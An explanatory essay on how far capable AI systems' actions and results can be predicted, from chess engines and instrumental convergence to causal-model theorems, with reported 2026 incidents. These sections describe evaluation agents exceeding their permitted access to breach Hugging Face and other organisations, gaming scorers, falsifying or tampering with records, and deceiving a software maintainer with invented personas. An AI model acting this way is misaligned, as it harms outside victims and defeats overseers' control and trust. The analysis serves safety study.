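The wider the gap in Elo ratings, the surer we can be of the result. Whether the next move also becomes harder to predict depends on the observer. Regan and Haworth's engine matched the moves of strong players more often than those of weak ones, and a beginner's blunders are hard to guess too. The difference is clearest when an observer of fixed skill watches a system improve past her own level, because she becomes surer of the result but less sure of the next move.

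### A drive to the airport

Yudkowsky's companion post, *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), gives an example that doesn't involve chess. You are visiting a distant city, and a local friend offers to drive you to the airport. At each junction you don't know whether he will turn left, turn right or go straight on, so ten junctions allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences of turns. Yet even before you get into the car, you are confident that you will arrive at the airport, and you would be equally confident if he lived on the other side of the city.

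Forecasters usually start from the present and work forwards, as astronomers do with the planets, but sometimes they can skip the intermediate steps. If a coin shows heads and someone flips it over every minute, it will show heads after 100 minutes and tails after 37, because an even number of flips leaves it unchanged. In the car, you can predict the destination without predicting any of the turns or even knowing where you started. You do need to know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, that he plans well enough to get you there, and that he knows the city.

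A reader objected in the comments on the post that a pinball always ends up in the hole at the bottom, although nobody can calculate its bounces and gravity isn't intelligent. Other readers replied that if you block the hole, the ball comes to rest somewhere else, whereas if you close a road, your friend takes another one and still arrives. You can also work out where the ball will end up from the chances of each bounce alone, but probabilities for each of Kasparov's moves don't tell you whether he will win.

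Another reader thought nothing needed explaining, since every control system behaves this way. If you set a thermostat to 20 degrees, you can predict the room's temperature next Tuesday but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. This is correct, so the pattern doesn't require intelligence or superior skill. But you can't predict what the thermostat or the driver will do because you lack facts about the weather or the streets, whereas chess moves are hard to predict even though you can see the whole board and know all the rules.

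### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Suppose Kasparov plays a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky says he is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. To predict what either will play in a given position, he can only pick the move that looks best to him, so he makes the same prediction for both. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his prediction of the game's result.

Arbital makes this contrast exact with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves in a game against you, you write down a probability for every legal move. RandomBlue chooses its moves at random using your probabilities, so if you gave castling 60%, it castles 60% of the time. In every position, you make the same forecast of the next move for both players, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

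Suppose that ten times in a game there are two moves you can't decide between, one fine and the other losing. You give each 50%. Deep Blue calculates far enough to find the good move all ten times. RandomBlue picks between them at random, so its chance of choosing the good move all ten times is 1 in 1,024.

Arbital attributes the difference to your lack of logical omniscience, meaning that you don't know everything that follows from what you know. If you could work out the consequences of every move, you would know which of the two moves loses and give Deep Blue a 0% chance of playing it. RandomBlue would draw from that better list, so it would never play the losing move either. With unlimited time to calculate, you could use the probabilities of the moves to work out the probability of every possible game, and so of every result. Because you don't have that time, your belief that Deep Blue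 will find the good move is extra knowledge that the list doesn't contain.

Good calibration on single moves is weak evidence of understanding. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events she gives a 5% chance happen 5% of the time. Arbital notes that if Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you give each of them 5%, you are certain to be well calibrated. An observer who knows only how the pieces move could do this without having any idea who will win.

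A simpler case is someone trying to open a combination lock whose four-digit code you don't know. Whether she knows the code or is guessing, you should give each possible digit a 10% chance at every step, so the four digits together carry 13.3 bits of surprise for you. But she is certain to open the lock if she knows the code, and has only a 1 in 10,000 chance if she is guessing.

You can't predict the digits that someone who knows the code will enter at the lock because you don't know the code yourself. Once someone tells you the code, you can predict every digit. Chess is different because you already know the rules and the position, which determine which moves win. You haven't worked out what follows from them, and the only way to do so is to do the calculation or have a machine do it.

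### What a surprising move means

If Deep Blue makes a move that you thought very unlikely, you should expect to lose sooner, but if RandomBlue makes the same move in the same position, you should expect to win sooner. According to Arbital, this is because Deep Blue chooses the move it rates highest, so when it plays a strange move instead of the one you thought best, the strange move is probably better than you estimated. RandomBlue draws its move at random, regardless of how good the move is.

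An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Deep Blue has an ordinary move that gives it a 60% chance of winning, and it can also sacrifice its queen. You think there is a 5% chance that the sacrifice is brilliant and wins 99% of the time, and a 95% chance that it is a blunder and wins only 5% of the time. Deep Blue can tell which, so you think there is a 5% chance that it will play the sacrifice. To isolate this one move, the example has Deep Blue play the rest of the game in either case.

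| | Deep Blue chooses this move | RandomBlue chooses this move |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning before the move | 62% | 57% |
| After the ordinary move | 60% | 60% |
| After the queen sacrifice | 99% | 10% |

The sacrifice carries 4.3 bits of surprise whether Deep Blue or RandomBlue plays it. If Deep Blue plays it, you can infer that the sacrifice is sound, but if RandomBlue does, you learn nothing about its quality, and it is still probably a blunder.

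This inference depends on the machine working properly. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver describes a baffling rook move that Deep Blue made near the end of its first game against Kasparov in 1997. Kasparov won the game, but he took the move as a sign that the machine had seen extraordinarily far ahead. According to one of Deep Blue's designers, a bug had kept the program from selecting a move, so it picked one at random. Kasparov was playing something like RandomBlue for that turn, so his conclusion was wrong, though it would have been right if Deep Blue had been working properly.

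### Means that serve most goals

Some useful forecasts are about the means an agent will use, which fall between its next action and the final result. Arbital gives the example of finding a giant alien machine that seems very well designed. If it had superconducting cables, we could guess that it moves electrical power efficiently, even if we had no idea what the power was for. Such guesses rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that certain means, such as resources and continued operation, are useful for most goals, so capable agents with very different goals will tend to pursue them.

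The thesis applies only if the useful means are among the options the system considers. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* says that an agent will use such strategies if it picks actions by how likely they are to achieve its goal and if the strategies are within the range it can effectively search. A chess program searches only chess moves, so we can predict that it will usually keep its pieces, which help with most ways of winning, and that it won't try to earn money. To resist being switched off, a system would also need to know that it runs on a computer, that the computer has a switch, and that its goal is less likely to be achieved if someone presses the switch.

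*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021), the best-known formal support for this, proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions (goals expressed as numbers) make it optimal to keep more options open. In a toy example, an agent stands between two corridors. The left one leads to one room and the right one to nine, and the agent will go to its favourite room and stay there. If every ranking of the ten rooms is equally likely, its favourite is on the right 90% of the time. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's tastes can therefore give each room only a 10% chance, but can predict with 90% confidence which way the agent will turn. Being switched off is like taking the left corridor, because a system that is off stays in one state, while one that is running can still reach many.

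The 90% comes from counting every possible ranking equally, but developers don't choose goals at random. If someone builds an agent to prefer the room on the left, it will go left. A program whose task is to back up files and then shut down has no reason to stay on. The theorem also concerns optimal behaviour, and Turner has since argued that training a system with a reward doesn't generally produce a system that tries to maximise that reward.

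In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked which choices perfectly rational agents would favour if their desires were random. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, or give it more choices later. He found no such general bias towards the other means on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. Yampolskiy goes much too far when he calls instrumental goals "universal" and says that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on them. The mathematics supports a tendency whose strength depends on the environment and on how people choose the goals.

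### Replies to Vinge

In *The Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and described science-fiction writers running into an opaque wall across the future, with the "unknowable" beyond it. Calling the future unknowable is a much stronger claim than Vinge's principle, which concerns only exact actions.

Bostrom replied that he was not at all sure it was true. He pointed out that if nobody could know anything about the world after superintelligence, nobody would have a reason to try to influence it. He then made some forecasts, which Yampolskiy quotes. A superintelligence would start to colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents were competing, we could use economics to predict some of their actions. And since people will build these systems and can influence their values, the future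 should settle into one of a fairly small number of states, each containing as much as possible of whatever its rulers value.

Matter and energy are useful for most purposes, so the forecast about space is an application of instrumental convergence and is open to the same doubts. The forecast from values is more informative, but it also assumes that the system will have the values its builders intended. Bostrom accepted that a superintelligence might end up with values nobody intended, though he said this would take a serious mistake. If such mistakes are likely, knowing what the builders wanted is of little help in predicting the result.

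The physicist Michael Nielsen took a more cautious approach. In the passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he called it ridiculous to claim that we can't make useful predictions about a world with dominant AI, and suggested starting with what the laws of physics exclude. Yampolskiy adds an example from Arbital, that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Such exclusions are probably the safest forecasts available, but they leave a vast range of possibilities open and depend on our having the right laws. Arbital asks how well people in the 10th century could have set limits on 20th-century technology. Modern physics is far better tested than anything they had, so the comparison doesn't refute Nielsen, but it is a reason for care in fields we understand less well, such as human psychology.

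In an email debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge defended a milder version of his point, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He said he enjoyed speculating about what would follow, and ranked several scenarios by likelihood. The economist Robin Hanson complained that Vinge now seemed to mean only that big changes would come.

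In the same debate, the programmer Hal Finney responded to the analogy that we will understand superhuman minds no better than insects understand us. He noted that a butterfly has a very crude model of people as large animals to avoid, and that this model is good enough for the butterfly's purposes. Lice and cockroaches have thrived alongside humans for millennia without understanding human society. Finney concluded that we too might predict the aspects of a superior mind's behaviour that are simple enough for us to represent. But a model this crude can leave out serious dangers, such as pesticides in the butterfly's case.

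### When the expected result doesn't happen

Confidence in the result can't be much higher than confidence in the goal. Suppose you are 90% sure that your friend is driving you to the airport, but think there is a 10% chance he is taking you to a surprise party. If he reaches his destination 99% of the time, your chance of arriving at the airport is about 89%. A perfect driver would raise it only to 90%. As a system becomes more capable, more of the remaining uncertainty about the result comes from uncertainty about the goal. If we are wrong about the goal, a more capable system is also less likely to reach the predicted result by mistake.

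Forecasts also become weak when capable agents have conflicting goals. "Deep Blue will win" was a safe prediction against almost anyone except Garry Kasparov, the player it was built to beat. *Chess and Informatics* records their 1997 match as 3.5–2.5 to Deep Blue. The machine won two games, lost one and drew three, so predicting that it would win each game would have been right only twice in six games. If two copies of a much stronger engine play each other, we can be sure that both will play better than we could, but we have no idea which will win.

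Even without an opponent, skill can't guarantee success if the task depends on events nobody can foresee. The research group AI Impacts discusses stories in which a confined AI says something to its operator that slightly changes the operator's tone of voice in his next conversation, setting off a chain of events that ends with the AI in control of deadly factories. It argues that chaos theory makes such plans ridiculous. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, each additional ten days of forecasting requires measurements about 1,000 times as precise.

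This is a good objection to plans that have to work without correction, but it is much weaker against an agent that can observe and adjust. Your friend couldn't have predicted the traffic when he left home, but he can go round a jam when he sees one. Whether a system will reach its goal therefore depends partly on how often it can check its progress and change course, as well as how far ahead it can predict.

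### Effects that the goal leaves out

A correct forecast that a system will reach its goal doesn't tell us what else it will do on the way. If a friend is driving you to the airport, you can be certain that you'll get there without knowing whether he'll run a red light. If he arrives in every case, the chance that he runs one is the share of his routes and driving styles that involve doing so, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. More evidence of his driving skill doesn't narrow that range. You would need to know whether he cares about red lights, or whether something prevents him from running them.

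This problem is easy to miss in chess because the goal covers nearly everything that matters in the game. Nobody minds which pieces an engine loses if it wins. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice who can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board still knows that it won't knock the board over. An agent that can run commands on a company's computers has no such boundary unless someone builds one. Its developers may correctly predict that it will finish a report by noon and still not know whether it will delete a colleague's files to free up disk space.

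Yampolskiy argues that there are infinitely many paths to every desirable state, and that the great majority are unsafe, most with negative side effects. But counting paths doesn't tell us which one a system will take. Most possible routes to an airport are long detours that a driver would ignore, and a capable planner likewise chooses from the small set of efficient routes. The danger is that it judges efficiency only by what its goal or constraints include. If running a red light saves a minute and nothing in the goal or constraints counts against it, a better planner is more likely to find that shortcut.

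## Actions that developers did not foresee

Some shortcuts are easy to foresee, such as a driver in a hurry running a red light. Programs that search through many possible actions also find shortcuts that nobody foresaw. Such a program repeatedly generates a candidate action and scores it against the goal, without checking whether the action resembles anything the developers had in mind. The developers write the scoring rule and limit what the program can try, but they don't go through the candidates.

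The number of attempts matters here as much as cleverness. Suppose a program finds a strange way to reach the goal in one attempt out of 10,000. A developer who watches 100 attempts has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If the program makes 30,000 attempts, it has a 95% chance of finding it at least once, and once is enough for a program that keeps whatever scored best.

Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people can't survey in advance all the strategies it might use. The classic cause is superior intelligence, which produces Vingean uncertainty, but weaker systems can also be uncontainable if they consider options that people overlook. He suggests that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms can be seen as examples of this.

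A small enough domain, such as tic-tac-toe, limits what even a superior player can do. Yudkowsky adds that this holds only while the program can affect nothing outside the game. If it could turn its own circuits into a radio transmitter and bribe a bystander, it would have far more than nine options. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported something similar from an automated search for a circuit that would oscillate. One of the circuits the search produced worked as a radio receiver and picked up oscillations from nearby computers instead of generating its own.

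Strong cognitive uncontainability means that a strategy depends on facts people don't know, so they wouldn't recognise that it would work even if they saw it beforehand. Someone trying to cool a house in the 11th century would have understood a plan to run river water over its surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they didn't know the physics that makes it work.

As with the chess engine, an observer can understand the search procedure without knowing what it will find. Seeing the plan would be enough in the ordinary case, but in the strong case the observer would also have to learn the missing facts.

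### Falling towers and move 37

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand stories from researchers who evolve designs by computer. Their programs copy the best designs in a population with small random changes, score the copies and repeat. Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures that could travel, so he scored them by speed. Some evolved into tall towers that gained speed by falling over.

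To stop his digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, Charles Ofria had his program test every mutant in a separate environment and remove any that reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates levelled off, then began to rise again, because the organisms had evolved to respond to the test environment's inputs by not reproducing. Ofria changed the test so that organisms could no longer identify it by its inputs. Organisms then evolved that performed the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, at random, so a fast mutant could appear no faster than its parent during the test and avoid removal. Random mutation has no foresight, so none of this required more intelligence than the researcher had.

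The best-known surprise from a system stronger than its human opponent is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, in March 2016. Professionals would hardly ever play such a move, and some commentators first took it for a mistake. A network in AlphaGo that was trained on human games estimated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game. Two games later Lee, though the weaker player, made a move that was just as unexpected to AlphaGo, which had also given it about a 1 in 10,000 chance. He won that game, his only win of the match.

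Move 37 was a welcome surprise because AlphaGo's developers wanted it to win. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, began a public list of a less welcome kind of surprise, called specification gaming. This is behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving what its designers intended. In one of her examples, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game for points. The boat circled, hitting the same targets and repeatedly catching fire, and outscored human players without finishing the race.

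Language-model agents also act in ways their developers did not foresee, and they have far more options. The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post showing a particular update time, on a website that offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time. The training procedure rewarded this, which makes similar behaviour more likely later.

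### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can break into a program using one specified flaw. To prove success, an agent retrieves a "flag", a piece of data from inside the target. OpenAI therefore knew the agents' aim, to get a passing score on an assigned task, and each agent had instructions to use only the specified flaw.

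OpenAI expected the agents to work separately, each in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct access to the internet. One internal service supplied them with software packages. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the most that the models could do.

From 8 July, agents used that service to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, counts about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of those agents later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By 13 July they had run their own commands on its servers and taken private data and code. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to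 be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help other agents. Someone forecasting from the assigned aim alone would have predicted that they would not volunteer. OpenAI thinks this cooperation came from training in which agents had an official tool for working together and benefited from using it.

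Identifying the model responsible took over a week. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent system was responsible but not which model the system used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own model on 20 July, after an alert about activity on its systems, and announced the link the next day.

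The fuller explanations came on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, and the investigators sometimes took a while to notice the errors this introduced. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, though every case the investigators found was a small test. Their remit did not include how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry, including that question, could take weeks or months.

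The best-supported part of the explanation concerns broken tasks. The benchmark has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and its creators estimate that 30–40% can't be solved in the intended way. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part.

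### Answers or the scorer

Accounts of the agents' motive differed. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets to pass the test. OpenAI's technical report also describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR, however, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked.

METR's evidence comes from what the agents wrote in their chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning before each action. (Saying that an agent "wanted" or "believed" something is shorthand for what it wrote there.) An AI classifier tagged every reason given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or in records of other runs in 89, so it found both in at least 86. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of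 the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not check these labels closely and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart, so the accounts differ in emphasis.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to work out the flags without doing the tasks. But the scorer still mattered to them because they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI had not switched on any such check. METR believes that the agents could have had a perfect score by handing in the flags they already had, and that the attack on Hugging Face was unnecessary.

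Either account would have led an observer to expect the agents to go wherever people store test data and records of past runs, and Hugging Face is an obvious place. But the accounts lead to different predictions about what the agents would do next. An agent that wants answers can stop once it has them, whereas one that fears the scorer has a reason to tamper with its own records, as many of these agents tried to do.

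### The UK institute's 122 runs

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had its own incident with agents it had set to find protected data in a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' filters against hacking. It did not expect the agents to use that access against real people. It had not told them not to, because it was not clear that models with alignment training (training to behave as their developers intend) needed that instruction.

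Agents took 19 actions outside the exercise, spread across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts this among the first public cases of an agent targeting identified real people with deception. One agent also left public notes offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left.

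The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the 28th, contained the incident within about an hour, and published an account about a week later. They could explain part of the activity by a faulty prompt, which in some runs had led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. In other runs, the agent had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly and still went outside it. AISI is also unsure whether the agents understood they were dealing with real people or thought this was part of a fictional test.

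### Three break-ins that Anthropic found later

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. Claude models had been assigned hacking exercises in these tests, some in an environment run by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic expected that environment to be sealed off from the internet, but Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left it connected.

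Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Three models were involved, and Defense One's *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that each took a different approach. Knowing what the models were trying to do would not have been enough to predict how any of them would do it.

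The earliest incidents dated from April, about three months before anyone at Anthropic knew of them. GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* says that none of the organisations had detected the activity at the time, while State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) says that two of the three had not. Once Anthropic looked into the incidents, the main explanation was simple. It had told the models to hack and had not known that they could reach real targets.

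Pinsent Masons, another law firm, mentions commentators who wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt. Outright invention is unlikely, because Hugging Face discovered its intrusion before OpenAI knew the cause, and the software platform GitHub confirmed to AISI that some of the agents' actions had broken its rules. However, the companies had a lot of control over how the incidents were described. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's account, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where it notes otherwise.

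### Whether anyone could have predicted it

The testers were wrong about different things. Anthropic was wrong about the test environment, which had an open connection that even a complete theory of how Claude works would not have revealed. Someone who knew about the connection could easily have predicted the kind of action, though not the victims. AISI knew its environment was open but misjudged how the agents would use it. OpenAI was wrong about both the environment and the agents' behavior, since it didn't know about flaws in its sandbox and its agents cooperated in ways it had not intended.

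OpenAI also had plenty of warning. On 8 May an agent that couldn't open the files linked to its spreadsheet task tried to break through the internal service to reach them. Within a week other agents were leaving each other notes on the service, and one had used someone else's exposed login to search Hugging Face for a missing file. By 26 May agents had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team had seen some of this activity. In late June agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the service. An alert led security staff to that test on 27 June, and they advised that there was no need to stop it. The service broke down on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July, the day before the new message board appeared.

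Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed warning signs or failed to act on them. Anyone who had read all the records on 7 July could have forecast that agents given impossible tasks would contact each other, get out to the internet and use stolen logins, possibly at Hugging Face. But the records were spread across several teams, and OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not understand at the time that the agents were communicating, so the failure was partly in passing on information.

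The scale of the attack was harder to foresee. One of METR's investigators, who studies such behaviour for a living, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the scale surprised her. The individual steps were even harder to foresee, because some relied on flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. An engineer shown those steps on 7 July might well have said that they wouldn't work. Strictly, this meets Yudkowsky's definition of strong uncontainability, though in a mild form, since the engineer could have tested the steps and wouldn't have needed to learn any new physics.

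Prediction also became much easier once the attack was under way. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. By the afternoon of 11 July, someone watching the board could have correctly predicted an agent's next project nine times out of ten.

Whether AISI foresaw the action depends on how broadly we describe it. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, notes that AISI had recently found cheating in every leading model it tested for this behavior. AISI could therefore safely predict that some agents would cheat, but that prediction gave testers little idea of what to block. A prediction that an agent would invent people to vouch for its code would have been far more useful, but AISI did not foresee deception of that kind.

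Faulty tests explain much of what happened, but it is difficult to say exactly how much. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks infrastructure it should leave alone during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold with the software and instructions that customers get. This result is preliminary and comes from the company responsible, but if it holds, test conditions greatly affect how often such attacks occur. Clear rules alone did not prevent them, however. METR found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and nearly all of them carried on.

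Broken tasks also turn up outside security tests. The agent in May had a spreadsheet with links it couldn't open, and office workers run into missing files and dead links every day. Repairing ExploitGym would remove one source of pressure on the agents, but it would still be unclear what they will do the next time a task is impossible.

### Missing from the collections

Collections of surprises leave out the runs in which nothing surprising happened. AISI is unusual in publishing enough data to calculate rates. Mythos 5 went outside the exercise in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of 44. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in 47,000 if each involved a single run. This rate isn't comparable with AISI's, because in most of Anthropic's runs the models may never have had a real outside target within reach. Krakovna and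 Lehman's group gathered stories without such totals, so their collections show that search can produce surprises but not how often.

Surprises that nobody noticed are missing too. Anthropic found its three only because another company's accident prompted it to look. Records of known incidents often lack information that investigators need. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that contributions to the current databases are voluntary and usually omit sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought.

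The three organisations also have not published the probabilities that their testers gave beforehand to an agent contacting other agents, leaving the test environment or deceiving a stranger. Without those numbers, we can't score the testers' predictions, calculate how surprising the actions were in bits, or distinguish actions that testers had considered and thought unlikely from those they had never thought of.

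## Known goals and unknown beliefs

The agents that attacked Hugging Face carried on partly because they wrongly believed that a scorer would check their transcripts. If an observer had known how the scoring worked, and that the agents wanted a passing score and already had the flags, she would have expected them to stop. To predict that they would carry on, she would also have had to know about their false belief.

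An agent's actions depend on what it believes as well as what it wants. A driver who wants to reach the airport takes the motorway if he thinks it is clear and the back roads if he thinks it is jammed, whatever the traffic is actually like. The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned this into a general method of prediction called the intentional stance. You treat the thing as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. Then you predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants, given those beliefs.

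The method requires no view about minds. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps us guess what bears will do as the climate changes, whether or not they actually hold that belief.

The difficult step is working out what the agent ought to believe. An agent learns from experience what its actions do in some circumstances, but several different beliefs about other circumstances may fit that experience equally well. Bellot and colleagues asked how much this limits an observer who knows the system's goal, has unlimited data on its past behaviour, and can assume it always picks the option it expects to work best.

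### A model of causes

Their main tool is the structural causal model, a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from other variables and from unrecorded factors. Unlike a table of statistics, such a model also covers what would happen if someone changed a variable. To find out, you replace that variable's rule (say, the rule for a patient's blood pressure) with a fixed value, leave the other rules alone and recompute everything.

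One causal model describes the real environment, and another represents the AI system's picture of it. The second is a mathematical summary that matches the system's choices, and the paper doesn't claim that the system literally contains it. A belief here is any probability that follows from the second model, such as an 80% chance that a treatment will work. The system chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model, where utility measures how well things turn out on a scale from 0 to 1.

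A system is *grounded* in an environment if it has correct beliefs about the effects of each decision there. A system that has had a lot of trial and error in an environment is plausibly grounded in it. An observer with the same data can easily predict a grounded system by calculating which decision works best. Prediction gets harder when the environment changes.

A system is *weakly predictable* after a change if an observer can rule out at least one decision because some alternative does better in every internal model that fits the data. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. Ruling out one of ten drugs doesn't help much in predicting the prescription, but it is valuable if that drug is the dangerous one. With only two options, the definitions are equivalent.

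### Two treatments and two models

In the paper's running example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 so that as many patients as possible recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, coded as 0 or 1. Patients fall into five equally common types, which differ in hidden ways such as fitness.

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Recovers with treatment 0 | Recovers with treatment 1 |
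|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

Neither the AI nor the observer can see a patient's type. Both know only how often each result occurs, for example that 40% of patients on treatment 1 have blood pressure 1 and recover. Overall, treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%, so the observer can predict that the AI will choose treatment 1.

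Now the hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. Types 1 and 4 already had that value, so nothing changes for them. But there are no data on how types 2, 3 and 5 would respond with a blood pressure of 1. The AI's internal model has to fill this gap, and Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fill it differently.

| Internal model | Expected recovery with treatment 0 | Expected recovery with treatment 1 | The AI's choice |
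|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% (type 4) | 80% (types 1, 3, 4 and 5) | Treatment 1 |
| Second | 80% (types 2, 3, 4 and 5) | 40% (types 1 and 4) | Treatment 0 |

Both models are consistent with everything anyone has observed. The observer knows the AI's goal, and knows that its beliefs were correct in training and that it will choose optimally, but she still can't tell which of the two treatments it will give.

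The paper measures this uncertainty with the preference gap, the expected utility of one decision minus that of the other in the AI's model. With blood pressure fixed at 1, treatment 1 must work for types 1 and 4, so the AI must expect it to work for between 40% and 100% of patients. Treatment 0 works for type 4 but not type 1, which gives a range of 20% to 80%. The paper's lower bounds on the gap are therefore 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 for treatment 1 over treatment 0, and 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8 for treatment 0 over treatment 1. To rule out a treatment, the observer would need a lower bound above zero for the other one. The data do reduce her uncertainty, since without them both bounds would be −1.

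### What the first theorem requires

Theorem 1 generalises this calculation to any change that fixes some variables at known values *z*. Let *c* be whatever the AI can see about the case when it decides. For each decision *d*, the observer needs three numbers from the training data:

- *m*, the share of cases that looked like *c* and had the value *z* anyway
- *u*, the average utility in those cases
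- *s*, the share of cases that did not have the value *z*

The lowest utility that the AI could expect from *d* is

L(d) = u·m / (m + s)

and the highest is

H(d) = (u·m + s) / (m + s)

The observer can rule out a decision if and only if its H is lower than the L of some other decision.

The data give no information about the cases counted in *s*, all of which L treats as failures and H as successes. If the AI sees nothing about the patient before deciding, both denominators equal 1 and the formulas give −0.4 and −0.8 as before. Whenever the inequality fails for every pair of decisions, one can construct internal models that fit all the data but lead to different choices.

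A rearrangement that Bellot and colleagues don't give shows how demanding this condition is. Suppose the AI sees nothing beforehand and the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, as in the example. Let *q* be the share of training patients with blood pressure 1, and let *a* and *b* be the recovery rates of the two treatments among them. The observer can rule out the second treatment only if

a − b > (1 − q)/q

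In the example, *q* is 0.4, so the right-hand side is 1.5. Two recovery rates can't differ by more than 1, so no results from these patients could have made the AI predictable. If 90% of the training patients had had blood pressure 1, a difference of just over 11 percentage points would have been enough.

Watching the AI choose treatment 1 another million times wouldn't help either. The observer could already predict those choices, and they contain no information about what the AI expects to happen if someone changes the patients' blood pressure.

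This is a strict standard of prediction, because it requires certainty across every model that fits. An observer who only wants to bet sensibly could do better. If she thinks the AI treats a drug-induced blood pressure of 1 like a natural one, with no hidden factor linking blood pressure to recovery, she can infer that it expects recovery rates of 100% for treatment 1 and 50% for treatment 0, and she should bet that it will choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues prove a more cautious version of this point, that knowing even part of the causal structure in the AI's model narrows the bounds. They describe the lack of probabilities over models as a possible limitation of their work.

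### Other changes and weaker assumptions

Data from more than one environment help the observer predict the AI's choice. When a system is grounded in several environments, in which experimenters have fixed different variables, Theorem 2 lets the observer combine the most informative bounds. In the limiting case, the AI has already trained on patients taking the second drug, so the observer can calculate its choice directly.

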